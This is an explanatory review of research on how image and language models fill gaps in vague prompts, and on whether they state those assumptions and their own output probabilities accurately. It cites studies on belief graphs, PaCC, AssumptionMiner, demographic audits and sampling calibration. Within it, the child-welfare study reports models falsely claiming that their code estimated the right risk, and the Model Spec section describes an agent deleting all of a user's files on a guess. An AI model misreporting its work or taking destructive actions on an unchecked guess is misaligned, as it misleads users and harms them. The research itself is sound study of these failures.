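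Questions clearly help when the user has a definite picture in mind, though the human ratings are less impressive than they look. Raters compared four pictures with each target, three from different versions of the system and one drawn without questions. Picking at random would put one of the three first 75% of the time, and raters did so in 79% to 97% of cases.

The best questioner didn't use the belief graph. It worked from the conversation so far and some written principles for good questions. The version that read the graph relied too heavily on the importance scores, which were sometimes poor. So the experiment supports asking questions but gives little reason to think the graph improves them. People might still find a graph useful to read, but the evidence for that is mostly about what they expect. In the survey, 88% of respondents thought a graph of the things in the picture could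 help or was likely to. That includes the 35% of respondents who chose the weakest positive answer, "could help".

A more basic limit is that the graph, as Hahn and colleagues state, "does not correspond to the distribution over outputs" of the image model. The 35% for the fork comes from the language model and describes the detailed prompts that model would write. If the system generates images directly from "homemade breakfast on a wooden table", the image model might include a fork in nearly every picture or in very few. The system could make the number accurate by writing a fork into 35% of its prompts, much as FairT2I samples a sex and adds it to the text. Otherwise, the graph is only the language model's prediction of what the image model will draw.

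### From graph to picture in PaCC

The successor to this system is the Proactive Co-Creator (PaCC). *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) presents it as a way for people to correct assumptions before a finished picture can anchor their thinking. One of the paper's examples is "a cat hosting a party for its bunny friends".

PaCC sends this prompt to a language model in two parallel requests. One returns the graph. The cat and the bunnies have solid borders because the user mentioned them, and a patio that the system inferred has a dashed border. Lines between items show relationships, such as "hosting". Each attribute, such as the cat's breed, comes with two or three candidate values. Separate controls cover the lighting, the art style and the camera angle. The other request returns three questions, each with three to five answers and a "You Decide" button that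 lets the system choose.

After the user answers questions and edits the graph, a third request compiles the changes into a new prompt. The user can compare this prompt side by side with the original and edit it before an image model draws the picture.

A setting called proactiveness controls how many inferred details the system adds to the graph. At the low level, the graph contains only what the user mentioned. At the medium level, the system may add a party table, and at the high level, a disco ball. Even at the low level, the picture will still need a floor, a light source and a cat of some breed, so it can depend on assumptions when the graph has no dashed borders to mark them.

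PaCC also estimates how likely each candidate value is, but hides the numbers to avoid clutter. As a result, users looking for surprises can't tell a near-certain value from a toss-up. However, if the estimates have the same origin as those of Hahn and colleagues, displaying "70%" could lead users to think that the image model itself draws that value in 70% of pictures.

Wang and Pushkarna tried PaCC with eight people from their own institution, most of whom worked in AI. The participants watched a ten-minute demonstration, used the system for half an hour on whatever they liked, and filled in a questionnaire. On a scale where 3 means no change and 5 means an increase, their average ratings were 4.09 for sense of agency, 3.89 for sense of control, 3.22 for ownership of the result, and 2.75 for authorship, meaning willingness to claim public credit.

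The clarifying questions were the only feature that all eight participants rated as giving them more agency than their usual tools. Four said the graph gave them more agency, and two said it gave them less. One designer said that the questions "highlighted my assumptions", which they could do even if the system had no assumptions of its own. Another participant, after choosing among options at every step, no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted. Lists of candidate answers can also anchor people to the options shown.

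The study had no control group, and participants compared PaCC with other tools from memory. Wang and Pushkarna rightly describe the findings as exploratory. The ratings also measure how people felt, not whether the items in the graph matched the pictures or whether the image model would have made the same choices without those items.

RECOMPOSER, which Li and colleagues developed at Apple, has a similar design and was tested with a somewhat better comparison. A planning model shows "model assumptions", including the demographics of a character, and the user confirms or rejects them before the image model starts. All eight participants used both this system and a chat interface, in varying order. Six used the planner to review and correct assumptions. One saw that the plan assumed an isometric drawing, realised that a flat one would be better, and changed it. Others were glad not to make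 some choices themselves, including an engineer who didn't feel qualified to choose colours. This sample also came from within one organisation, and the results are observations and interviews rather than measured effects.

### When a statement becomes a cause

Suppose a language model writes "the doctor is a woman", and the system adds that sentence to the image model's prompt. A same-noise comparison like those in *Strike a POSE*, with "man" in place of "woman", can show whether the sentence affected the picture. If the sentence is instead a caption written after the picture exists, changing "woman" to "man" would make the caption false but wouldn't change the picture.

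Like FairT2I, this answers the objection that a generator assumes nothing, but only for the altered system, not for the original generator working from the prompt "a doctor" alone.

Showing a statement early doesn't ensure that it affects the image, because it also has to reach the image model. RECOMPOSER lets users set the influence of each item in the plan, and an item set to "none" stays on the screen but is left out of the prompt. PaCC has a less obvious version of the same gap. Its last request is based on the user's answers and edits, so an inferred patio that the user saw but didn't change may never enter the final prompt. If the picture still shows a patio, the image model could have added it independently because it has similar tendencies to the model that inferred it. The side-by-side view of the prompts is a better place to check for this than the graph.

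The image model may also fail to follow a statement that does reach it. OpenAI warns developers that its current models can have difficulty placing elements precisely in structured layouts, and the experiment with seeds and object counts showed that starting noise can override even a number in the prompt. A picture may also match a statement that had no effect. If the rewritten prompt includes "in a white coat", but the image model gives nearly every doctor a white coat anyway, removing the words would change nothing. A caption written afterwards can't affect the picture, but its author can look at what the image model actually drew. The safest design would list the assumptions beforehand and check the picture against the list afterwards.

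Even a statement that passes every test explains only part of the process. It explains the woman in the picture by the word "woman" in the prompt, but the language model may have chosen that word at random.

### Vague pictures and varied sets

A generator could also avoid having to state some assumptions, and Hutchinson and colleagues propose two ways to do this. In the first, "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the picture should leave open whatever the prompt leaves open. They suggest drawing stick figures, showing people with their backs turned, and blurring the parts of the scene that the prompt doesn't mention, the way a camera lens blurs whatever is out of focus.

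An image generator can leave only some of a prompt's gaps unfilled. A picture can hide a face, but it can't easily show a "bat" that might be either an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A stick figure is also a choice of style that the prompt didn't ask for, and someone who needs a portrait of a doctor for a brochure can't use one.

The second strategy, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", returns a set of pictures that covers the range of interpretations. If a user asked for "a boss", the system would show many different people. Users can then see what the request left open without reading anything. Hutchinson and colleagues consider this strategy more practical than the first for products that can return several images. They also note that it is difficult to measure diversity in a socially appropriate way and to decide which possibilities the set should represent.

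Six open details with two options each make 64 combinations, and a set of four pictures can also show at most four of them. As with reruns of a prompt, users can miss whatever stays the same, for instance if all four bosses are slim and wear dark suits. A written list can name these details in one line while the pictures show the ones that vary, so the two work better together.

Under both strategies, every picture should show what the prompt specifies. If someone asks for eight tall buildings, every picture should have a viewpoint from which the viewer can count eight. The pictures should vary only in what the prompt leaves open, and a request for German soldiers of the Second World War leaves much less open than a request for a boss.

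## Do language models list their assumptions, and are the lists right?

A language model that writes prose or code can add a list of assumptions to its answer. In 2024 Joseph Thacker, in *assumptions_made*, proposed a standard field of that name, in which AI agents would list the main assumptions behind each response. An agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions, such as calling a booking service. Thacker's example is the request "Make us dinner reservations at Malone's next Friday." The request doesn't specify the branch, the time or whether the children are coming, and the agent needs all three to make the booking.

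The field would also let one agent check another's work. If agent B's reply to agent A lists B's assumptions, A can correct a wrong one or ask the user for more information before the mistake spreads.

Anyone can try this by telling a chatbot to end every response with such a list, as Thacker suggests. But as with pictures, only a list that comes before the output can affect it. If the agent has already called the booking service, a list at the end can't prevent a wrong booking.

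### From a login program to a list

Wu's AssumptionMiner is a working tool of this kind for code. Its main example is the login program that protects passwords with MD5. The prompt is for a system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token, a string that shows the user has already logged in. The code is fewer than a dozen lines long, and the tool's list of its assumptions includes MD5, tokens that never expire, a one-by-one search of the records, and sessions kept only in memory, so a restart would log everyone out.

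The tool works in four steps:

1. A language model writes the program from the prompt.
2. A model receives the prompt and the finished program, with instructions to find every design decision that the prompt didn't require and name a realistic alternative to each. It turns each decision into a record with a description, a confidence score, a severity rating and one of six categories: input validation, data format, error policy, persistence (how the program stores data), performance and security.
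3. An ordinary program links each record to lines of code. It parses the code into a tree of nested parts, looks for words from the record in the kinds of parts where that category usually appears, and narrows the match to the smallest piece that fits.
4. The developer accepts, rejects or edits each record. If the developer changes MD5 to bcrypt, a stronger method, a model rewrites only the linked lines, using the five lines on either side as context.

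The last step keeps changes small. On a scale where 0 means identical, the bcrypt version differed from the original by 0.40, compared with 0.85 when a model rewrote the whole program. Across all tasks, the average was 0.24, compared with 0.55 for complete rewrites and 0.31 when a model received the whole program and edited it in place. However, 17% of AssumptionMiner's revised programs didn't compile, while every program from the other methods did. These failures happened mainly because assumptions depend on one another. For example, after a switch to bcrypt, a line that handles wrong passwords may still be written for the old method. Wu tested only whether the programs compiled, not whether they did what the developer wanted.

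Finding the right lines is also difficult. The tool accurately located 57% of 109 assumptions, compared with 61% for a plain keyword search, though the regions the tool marked fit slightly more tightly on average.

### How accurate the lists are

To measure accuracy, Wu compared the models' lists with reference lists for 180 programming tasks, which contain 676 assumptions in total. The score combines two quantities. Precision, $P$, is the share of the model's entries that match the reference list, and recall, $R$, is the share of the reference entries that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

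$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the reference list has five assumptions and a model lists four, three of which match. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. A model that listed only one assumption and got it right would have a precision of 1.00, but a recall of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.33. A high F1 therefore requires a list that is both accurate and reasonably complete.

| Method | F1, same category | F1, same decision |
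|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Two open models combined | 0.816 | 0.66 |
| Smallest open model | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Comments in the code only | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The first column uses a lenient rule, which counts an entry as correct if its category matches that of a reference entry that hasn't already been matched. For example, the program that finds two numbers with a given sum returns an empty list when no pair exists, and it stops at the first pair it finds. Both are error-policy assumptions, so a model that listed only the second could get credit for the first.

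In the second column, the description must also name the same decision, which lowers the combined models' score to 0.66. This score is also approximate, because a program judges whether two descriptions mean the same thing, and it agreed with human judgement on 24 of 30 sample pairs.

GPT-4o also wrote the reference lists, so its high scores partly measure agreement with itself. Two developers, one of them Wu, reviewed 111 of the entries and kept 109, which is good evidence that the entries are genuine assumptions. But they reviewed only what GPT-4o had proposed, so we can't tell from their review how many assumptions GPT-4o missed. The combined models' recall of 0.82 is therefore measured against lists that may omit some of the programs' assumptions.

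Some of the errors could do harm. One model listed the assumption that tokens expire after an hour, but the code had no expiry rule. A developer who trusted that entry would think the program was safer than it was. Models also missed assumptions that no particular word in the code signals, such as the one in the line `users = {}`, which keeps user data only in memory.

The wording of the instruction also matters. In an early trial on 30 tasks, telling a model only to list its assumptions gave an F1 of 0.41, while the two-part instruction to reason about each decision and then fill in a record gave 0.59. All of these results come from older models, and current ones may well do better.

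### A list about the code or about the process?

AssumptionMiner's algorithm takes the finished code as one of its inputs and gets the list of assumptions from a separate request, although Wu presents it as a system in which the model "jointly produces executable code and an explicit assumption layer". The score of 0.816 came from merging two models' lists for the same programs. At most one of those models could have written any given program, so the score measures skill at reading code.

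A list can therefore be right about the code without describing how the model produced it. The record format includes a field for "why the LLM made this choice", but none of the tests scores what the models wrote there. Wu acknowledges that why a model makes a particular assumption remains an open question.

This may not matter to a security reviewer, who mainly needs to know that MD5 is there. A developer can check an entry about MD5 by looking at the linked lines, but can't confirm the stated reason from any part of the program.

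### What models disclose without being asked

AssumptionMiner's instructions require a list of assumptions. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, measured what models disclose without being asked. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts risk from past records in child welfare, health care and employment.

In the child-welfare task, hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report about a child, and they need to know how likely another report is if they don't. Investigated families receive services that may prevent a second report, so a child who was in danger can look safe in past records. One remedy is to train the predictor only on cases that nobody investigated.

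That remedy assumes that, among children with identical records, the decision to investigate is unrelated to how the child would have fared without an investigation. Suppose hotline workers investigated whenever a caller sounded frightened but never recorded how callers sounded. The children who were not investigated would be safer than investigated children with the same records, so a predictor trained on the uninvestigated cases would underestimate the risk.

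When the prompt prescribed this remedy, nearly every answer implemented it correctly, but few named even one of the assumptions it depends on:

| Setting | Six models tested in August 2026 | Five newer models tested in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 4.0% | 36.0% |
| Health care | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Employment | 0.6% | 16.0% |
| All three | 2.4% | 21.1% |

The newer models did much better, but much of the gain came from one model. Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of its 30 child-welfare answers, while the other four newer models together did so in 25 of 120, or 21%.

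These assumptions also differ in kind from Wu's. They are conditions that must hold for the method to work, which is closer to the *HiddenLens* definition. The user had chosen the method here, but a user who has heard that a method works may not know when it fails, and would benefit from a sentence about it, even if the user was arguably responsible for knowing the assumption.

Models can also disclose a problem instead of correcting it. When the prompt gave no advice on method, 86 of the newer models' 150 child-welfare answers explained that past interventions distort the records, but included code that didn't correct for this. Of those 86 answers, 63 warned that their predictions were not estimates of risk without services. The warnings were accurate, but the user still got a predictor that was wrong for the decision.

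When the prompt described the setting in plain language, the August models made misleading claims in 131 of 1,619 answers, nearly always by falsely claiming that their code estimated the right risk. One answer described its output as a ranking of cases by risk "if a case were not screened in", but its code trained on both investigated and uninvestigated cases. The newer models made such claims in only 2 of 1,350 answers. On this task, they both disclose more and describe their code more accurately.

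### Recognising ambiguity but not asking

A model that doesn't mention an ambiguity may be unable to detect it, or may be able to detect it but answer anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection that marks which questions have several readings, as 575 of these did. An example of an ambiguous question is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

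Ten models received each question twice, once to answer and once to judge whether it was ambiguous. Another model then classified each answer as a direct reply, a refusal or a clarifying question. Most models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. When asked to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of them. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt reduced that rate further.

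The gap is large, but the first result doesn't establish that the models "knew" which questions were ambiguous. Many of them also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their correct labels may reflect a general tendency to use that label. The models also made this judgement in a separate run with a different prompt, so it doesn't show that they represented the ambiguity while answering.

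The study doesn't measure stated assumptions either. An answer that began "In the 1982 version" would tell the user which reading the model had taken, but none of the three categories separates such answers from others. The models are also old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. Still, the pattern extends beyond trivia. Wu cites HumanEvalComm, an earlier benchmark in which models usually wrote code instead of asking questions, even when the requirements were inconsistent or incomplete.

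Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible, because it rewards responses that human raters find helpful, and a question may look less helpful than an answer. Their experiments didn't test this explanation.

### What developers' rules require

The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (listed in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). In the same edition, OpenAI (2025) gave more specific guidance for models that take actions, which should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants and ask about them as appropriate. The example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

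In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Every underspecified prompt creates such a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the values, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model does and is uncertain about. An answer that presented a guess as something the user had specified would fall short of this value.

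A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what people want. With that information, an agent might choose the right branch of Malone's without asking, but it would still be assuming that the family wants its usual branch next Friday.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the new text with an older version and judged the two "philosophically and practically similar". But a written rule is not evidence of behaviour. According to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully meet the updated Spec.

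Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures", and aims to explain the rules it contains. Under this approach, whether Claude should state a guess, ask about it or act on it depends largely on the situation.

### When to state and when to ask

Phrases such as "when appropriate" don't specify which guesses are worth asking about. The desktop example suggests that this depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong guess would be.

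A question takes up the user's time even if the model would have guessed correctly. Call that cost $q$. A stated assumption takes a moment to read, at a cost of $r$, and costs more only if the guess is wrong, which happens with probability $p$. The user then notices in time with probability $n$ and pays a correction cost $c$, or fails to notice and suffers the full loss $L$. The expected cost of stating is:

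$$r + p\,[\,n c + (1-n) L\,]$$

Asking is better when this is greater than $q$. The table uses invented times. A question takes 0.5 minutes, reading a statement takes 0.1 minutes, and users notice 90% of wrong guesses.

| Request | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost if noticed | Cost if missed | Expected cost of stating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft picture of a doctor | 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | State |
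| Table at Malone's | 30% | 1 | 60 | 2.2 | Ask |
| Clean up the desktop | 5% | 600 | 600 | 30.1 | Ask |

The guess about the desktop is the most likely to be right, but it is also the one the agent most needs to ask about. The agent states its assumption after permanently deleting the files, so a user who notices a mistake can't undo it. Stating the assumption beforehand would help if the user read it in time. If the agent also waits for approval, it is in effect asking a question.

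The result for the doctor depends on users reading what the system states. If they noticed only half of the wrong guesses, stating would take up 0.7 minutes of their time, and asking would be better for the doctor too. The 90% figure may well be optimistic, because people often go along with an AI's choices. In an Anthropic study that Zhang and Coston cite, 86% of expert analysts' choices followed preferences that researchers had randomly assigned to the analysts' AI agents.

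Asking about everything isn't practical, though. Wu's programs average 3.8 listed assumptions in 10.7 lines of code, so a developer would face about one question for every three lines. Wu points out that stating assumptions avoids this initial burden. Stated assumptions also describe decisions the program actually contains, while a question asked beforehand may concern something that turns out not to matter. A sensible system would ask about the few points where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and state the others.

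A model doesn't need to state an assumption or ask a question about every gap in a request. For example, hardly anyone who requests a login program wants weak password protection, and a user who has never heard of MD5 couldn't usefully answer a question about it, so the model should use a strong method.

To choose between these options, a system has to recognise which assumptions would cause serious problems if they were wrong. AssumptionMiner includes severity ratings for this purpose, but a language model assigns them, and it can only rate the assumptions it finds. Security assumptions are the most important ones for a developer to catch, yet in Wu's tests every model scored only about 0.5 on them, even under the lenient matching rule. That figure is rough because the benchmark contains only five security assumptions.

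## How often does each default occur, and can a model state the probability?

Whether a system should state a guess or ask about it depends partly on how likely the guess is to be wrong, but a stated assumption such as "the person is a man" doesn't include a probability. The generator might show a man on nearly every run of that prompt, or on about half. A researcher can measure this by running the prompt many times and counting. Asking the model would be quicker, if models could accurately report how often they produce each default.

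### Counting people in 3,200 pictures

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, examined the people that two commercial image generators drew when the prompt didn't describe them. The generators were Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, tested in late January 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each model ran each prompt 400 times, for 3,200 pictures in total. Balestri fixed the resolution, left the other settings at their defaults and kept every picture. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, then assigned a gender, race and age to the largest face in each picture.

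| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

One model draws mostly women and the other mostly men, so the pooled figure of 61.5% women describes neither. The OpenAI model's default changes from a man to a woman when "a person" in the prompt becomes "someone". With 400 pictures per prompt, the standard error of each percentage is at most 2.5 points, so chance can't explain gaps this large.

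DeepFace labelled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's pictures and 96.9% of those in GPT's as white, or 96.4% overall. GPT's 1,600 pictures included 38 people labelled Black and six labelled Asian, while Gemini's included none of either. A count of zero doesn't prove that the probability is zero, but a rate of even 0.2% would produce at least one such picture in 1,600 about 96% of the time. Both models also drew mostly young adults, with average estimated ages of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

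Stable Diffusion already had a strong default in 2023, when Ghosh and Caliskan (cited by Balestri) found that its pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men. The 2026 counts show that a rule such as "image generators assume a man" no longer holds across models, or even across near-synonyms in one model.

The counts don't show where the defaults come from. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in its training data, but treats both products as black boxes, so the audit can't test this. It also can't separate the image model's own tendencies from the effects of any rewriting of the prompt. The word "photorealistic" may not be neutral either, since it may bring its own associations with the kinds of people who appear in photographs.

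### Reading skin tone, race and gender from a face

Skin tone is hard to measure in generated pictures because warm lighting darkens and reddens the pixels. Balestri therefore corrected each picture before measuring it:

1. A program evened out the contrast between light and dark areas, then averaged the result with the original picture.
2. It estimated the colour of the light from the brightest pixels in the background and corrected the whole picture for it. Leaving the face out of this estimate kept the program from treating warm skin as a colour cast and removing it.
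3. It located 468 points on the face and kept only the skin, without the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils or mouth.
4. It sorted the skin pixels into four groups by colour, took the largest groups until they covered at least 36% of the skin, and averaged them. It then found the closest shade on each of three published skin-tone scales.

The Monk skin-tone scale runs from 1, the lightest, to 10. GPT's averages for the four prompts were between 3.42 and 3.85, and Gemini's were between 4.16 and 5.14. On the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, about 94% of GPT's pictures for "a person" fell into the two lightest types, compared with 28% of Gemini's. Yet DeepFace labelled nearly the same share of the two models' people as white. The finding of over 96% "default white" therefore depends on a race classifier whose labels don't reflect the difference in skin tone between the two models' pictures.

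Even the corrected colours depend on style. Balestri reports that the women had darker measured skin than the men, and suggests that blush and warm make-up, which the generators often added to women, may be part of the reason. GPT's averages don't fit this pattern well, because its prompt with the most women, "someone", had the lightest average skin tone of the four.

Race and gender labels have a more basic problem, which is that a generated person has no ancestry or gender identity. A label can only be right about how the face would look to someone. DeepFace offers only two genders and gives each face one main race, which can be "white" or "Latino Hispanic" but not both, though many people are both. Balestri therefore treats the labels as consistent stand-ins for perceived gender and race.

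Classifiers can also make more mistakes with some groups than with others. In *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit that Balestri cites, commercial programs misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women more than 30% of the time. Such errors can make a default look more common than it is. If a generator draws 90 people who look white and 10 who don't, and the classifier labels six of those 10 as white, the audit will report that 96% look white. An annotation based on these labels should say that a person "appears to be" white or male, and readers should treat the percentage beside it as approximate.

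### When the generator doesn't recognise the prompt

A result can also be very common without reflecting any assumption about what the user asked for. Image generators return a picture even for words they don't recognise. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, give the example of "pagpag", a Tagalog word for a dish made from leftovers scavenged from rubbish dumps. Midjourney may return a painting of a woman whose face is covered by a cloud, and produces much the same picture for other prompts that have nothing to do with food, women or clouds.

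Simonen and colleagues call these "default images". They wrote prompts that seemed likely to trigger them, grouped the results by hand and identified ten recurring images. To look for default images in ordinary use, they took more than 750,000 Midjourney pictures, used a program to cluster them by visual similarity, and kept the clusters whose prompts had little in common. The last step is necessary because similar prompts, such as many requests for a cat, also produce similar pictures.

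If Midjourney usually draws the woman and the cloud for "pagpag", they are the default in the statistical sense. But "I assumed that pagpag was a woman" would be a bad explanation if an unrelated word would have produced the same picture. Changing the word can test this. In the demographic audit, replacing "a person" with "someone" changed the people GPT drew, so the output depended on the wording. If replacing one unfamiliar word with another changes nothing, the picture doesn't depend on what either word means. A useful note would then be "The generator may not have recognised 'pagpag'", which would prompt the user to describe the dish in other words.

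An annotation system that sees only one prompt and one picture can't write that note, because the evidence is in the pictures for other prompts. Users may not notice the problem either. Simonen and colleagues point out that people can imagine a connection between an attractive picture and their prompt.

Their explanation is that unfamiliar words don't steer the image towards any strong concept, so the model falls back on generic patterns from training. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it without access to Midjourney's internal workings. It would explain why adding a familiar word usually makes the default image disappear, and why people who write long prompts rarely see one.

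### "Assumed male" at 51% and at 96%

Suppose two generators each return a picture of a male doctor with the note "assumed male". One draws men in 51% of its runs and the other in 96%. The note is equally true of both pictures, and a man is the default for both generators, but they behave very differently:

| | 51% men | 96% men |
|---|---|---|
| Note beside the picture | "Assumed male" | "Assumed male" |
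| Women expected in 100 runs | 49 | 4 |
| Average number of runs until a woman appears | 2 | 25 |

A user who wants a picture of a woman can run the same prompt again with the first generator, but needs to change the prompt with the second. A single picture of a man is weak evidence of which generator produced it, because the second generator is only 1.9 times as likely as the first to produce one (0.96 divided by 0.51).

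The audit found a starker contrast between GPT, where 63.7% of pictures of "a person" showed a man, and Gemini, where 1.0% did. If Gemini labelled one of its few pictures of men "assumed male", the label would wrongly suggest that it usually draws men.

### Three probabilities for one answer

Suppose someone gives a language model the prompt "Invent a doctor. Man or woman? Answer in one word." "The probability that it says the doctor is a man" could mean three different numbers. The first is the probability that the model computes for "man" as the next token. The second is how often "man" appears when someone runs the prompt many times. The third is the number the model writes when asked, "If I gave you that prompt 100 times, how often would you say 'man'?"

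The first two should agree closely in this simple case. If the computed probability is 0.80 and the sampling program uses it unchanged, about 80 of 100 answers will be "man". They can differ if the sampling settings change the probabilities or if the answer is longer than a word. A story can show that a doctor is a man by using "he" or "Mr" or by mentioning his beard, at any point in the text. The probability of "he" at one point in one story covers only some of these cases, so estimating the total takes repeated sampling, as it does for pictures. The same applies if a model reasons in writing before it answers, because different reasoning can lead to different answers.

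The question about 100 runs is a new prompt, so the model computes new activations and scores for it and samples the token "80" from those scores. That number need not match the 0.80 the model computed for the original prompt.

Researchers sometimes have to choose between asking a model to state its probabilities, reading its token probabilities, and sampling it repeatedly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a study of the travel destinations that language models predict for different travellers, asks the models to state their probabilities because the other two methods were impractical at its scale. It defends this choice for measuring whether the stated figures are stable and consistent, but figures can be both without matching what the models would actually pick.

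A diffusion model has no next-token probability for "man", so the remaining options are to count how often its outputs show a man or to use a stated probability. A stated probability would usually come from a separate language model, like the 35% chance of a fork in the belief graph that Hahn and colleagues built.

### Measuring the gap

The usual measure of disagreement between two sets of probabilities is the total variation distance:

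$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

It is 0 when the two distributions agree and 1 when they have no outcome in common. The factor of one half is needed because a picture that shows a man in place of a woman would otherwise be counted twice, once as an extra man and once as a missing woman.

Suppose a system states that it draws "half men, half women", but 96 of 100 pictures show men. The stated and actual shares differ by 0.46 for men and 0.46 for women, so the distance is half of 0.92, or 0.46. With two outcomes, the distance from an even split can't exceed 0.50, so this statement is nearly as wrong as it could be.

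The count itself is only an estimate. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{100}} \approx 0.02$$

or two percentage points. A 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method, which works better than the simplest formula near 0% or 100%, runs from about 90% to 98% men. The true distance from "half and half" is therefore probably between 0.40 and 0.48. A generator that really drew equal numbers would produce 96 or more men in 100 with a probability of about 3 in 10<sup>24</sup>.

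Small samples also produce some distance by chance. A generator with a 50% chance of drawing a man will rarely draw exactly 50 men in 100 pictures. Its average distance from "half and half" is 0.04 with 100 pictures and 0.12 with ten. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) subtracts this expected distance and reports the remainder as the "excess" distance, which would be 0.42 in the example.

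### Describing a distribution without following it

Language models can correctly describe some distributions that they fail to produce. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 separate runs. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

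The 70% and 30% came from the prompt, so repeating them doesn't show that the model knows its own probabilities. The description matches the instruction but differs by 0.30 from what the model does. The same caution applies to an older result, in which a model's stated percentages described people's survey answers rather than its own output. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared models' answers with surveys of how groups of people answer the same questions. GPT-4's stated percentages had an average distance of 0.229 from the surveys. The probabilities it computed for the answer tokens had a distance of 0.550, worse than the 0.363 from giving every option the same probability.

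Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. In some of the tests by Jang and colleagues, the top two answers had scores at least 14 apart. Getting a 70:30 split from a gap of 14 would take a temperature $T$ of about 16.5 (from $e^{14/T} = 70/30$), but the service's maximum is 2.

The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to be part of the cause. Jang and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo-2, an open model, and found that the average distance from the requested distribution rose at every stage, from 0.236 before this training to 0.442 at the end. Further training of another model, Qwen2.5, on ordinary text and code caused no such increase. Rewarding a model for its single best answer may teach it to give that answer every time. The experiments didn't test details that a prompt leaves open. If the same thing happens with those, a chatbot could say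 that doctors vary and still write about the same kind of doctor on every run.

Newer and larger models have the same weakness. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found it in Gemini 3.0 Pro, and found that the order of options in the prompt changes how often models choose each one. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that as the requested probability of an answer rises, a model switches abruptly from almost never giving it as its first answer to almost always doing so.

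That study also tested whether a long list in one reply could replace separate runs. It can't, because later answers in a list depend on earlier ones. The number of times an answer appeared in a list of ten varied less than it would if the answers were independent, as if later answers were being adjusted to correct the total. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten imaginary doctors may therefore get a balance of men and women that ten separate requests would not produce.

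Arabi and colleagues approached the mismatch from the other side, by training the model's behaviour to fit the description. They told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. It gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%. Their training method has the model answer the same prompt many times and gives each answer $x_i$ a reward based on

$$A_i = 2\,\big(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

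where $q$ is the requested probability and $\hat{p}_{-i}$ is the share of the other answers that gave the same outcome. Answers that are too common get a negative value, and answers that are too rare get a positive one. After training, the probability of heads was 4.1%. That is still eight times too high, but the distance fell from 0.673 to 0.036. A developer who wanted "half men, half women" to be a true statement could in principle train a model in this way, or could leave the draw to an ordinary random number generator, as FairT2I does.

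### Asking models about their own answers

A test of self-knowledge has to compare the model's statement with its own sampled answers. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) did this with factual questions in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*. Their ideal response to "What is the main city of France?" would name Paris, plus Toulouse and Marseille if the model sometimes gives those answers, and state how likely the model is to give each.

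Their measure, SelfReflect, checks whether a summary carries the same information as a set of 50 sampled answers. A program takes another answer from the model and hides one word. A second language model then predicts the word twice, once given the summary and once given the 50 samples. If the summary is faithful, the two sets of predictions should be nearly the same. The score measures how much they differ, so lower is better. The table shows the scores, multiplied by 1,000, for three of the 16 models.

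| Model | One plain answer | Summary of possible answers | Summary after reasoning | Summary after reading 20 of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

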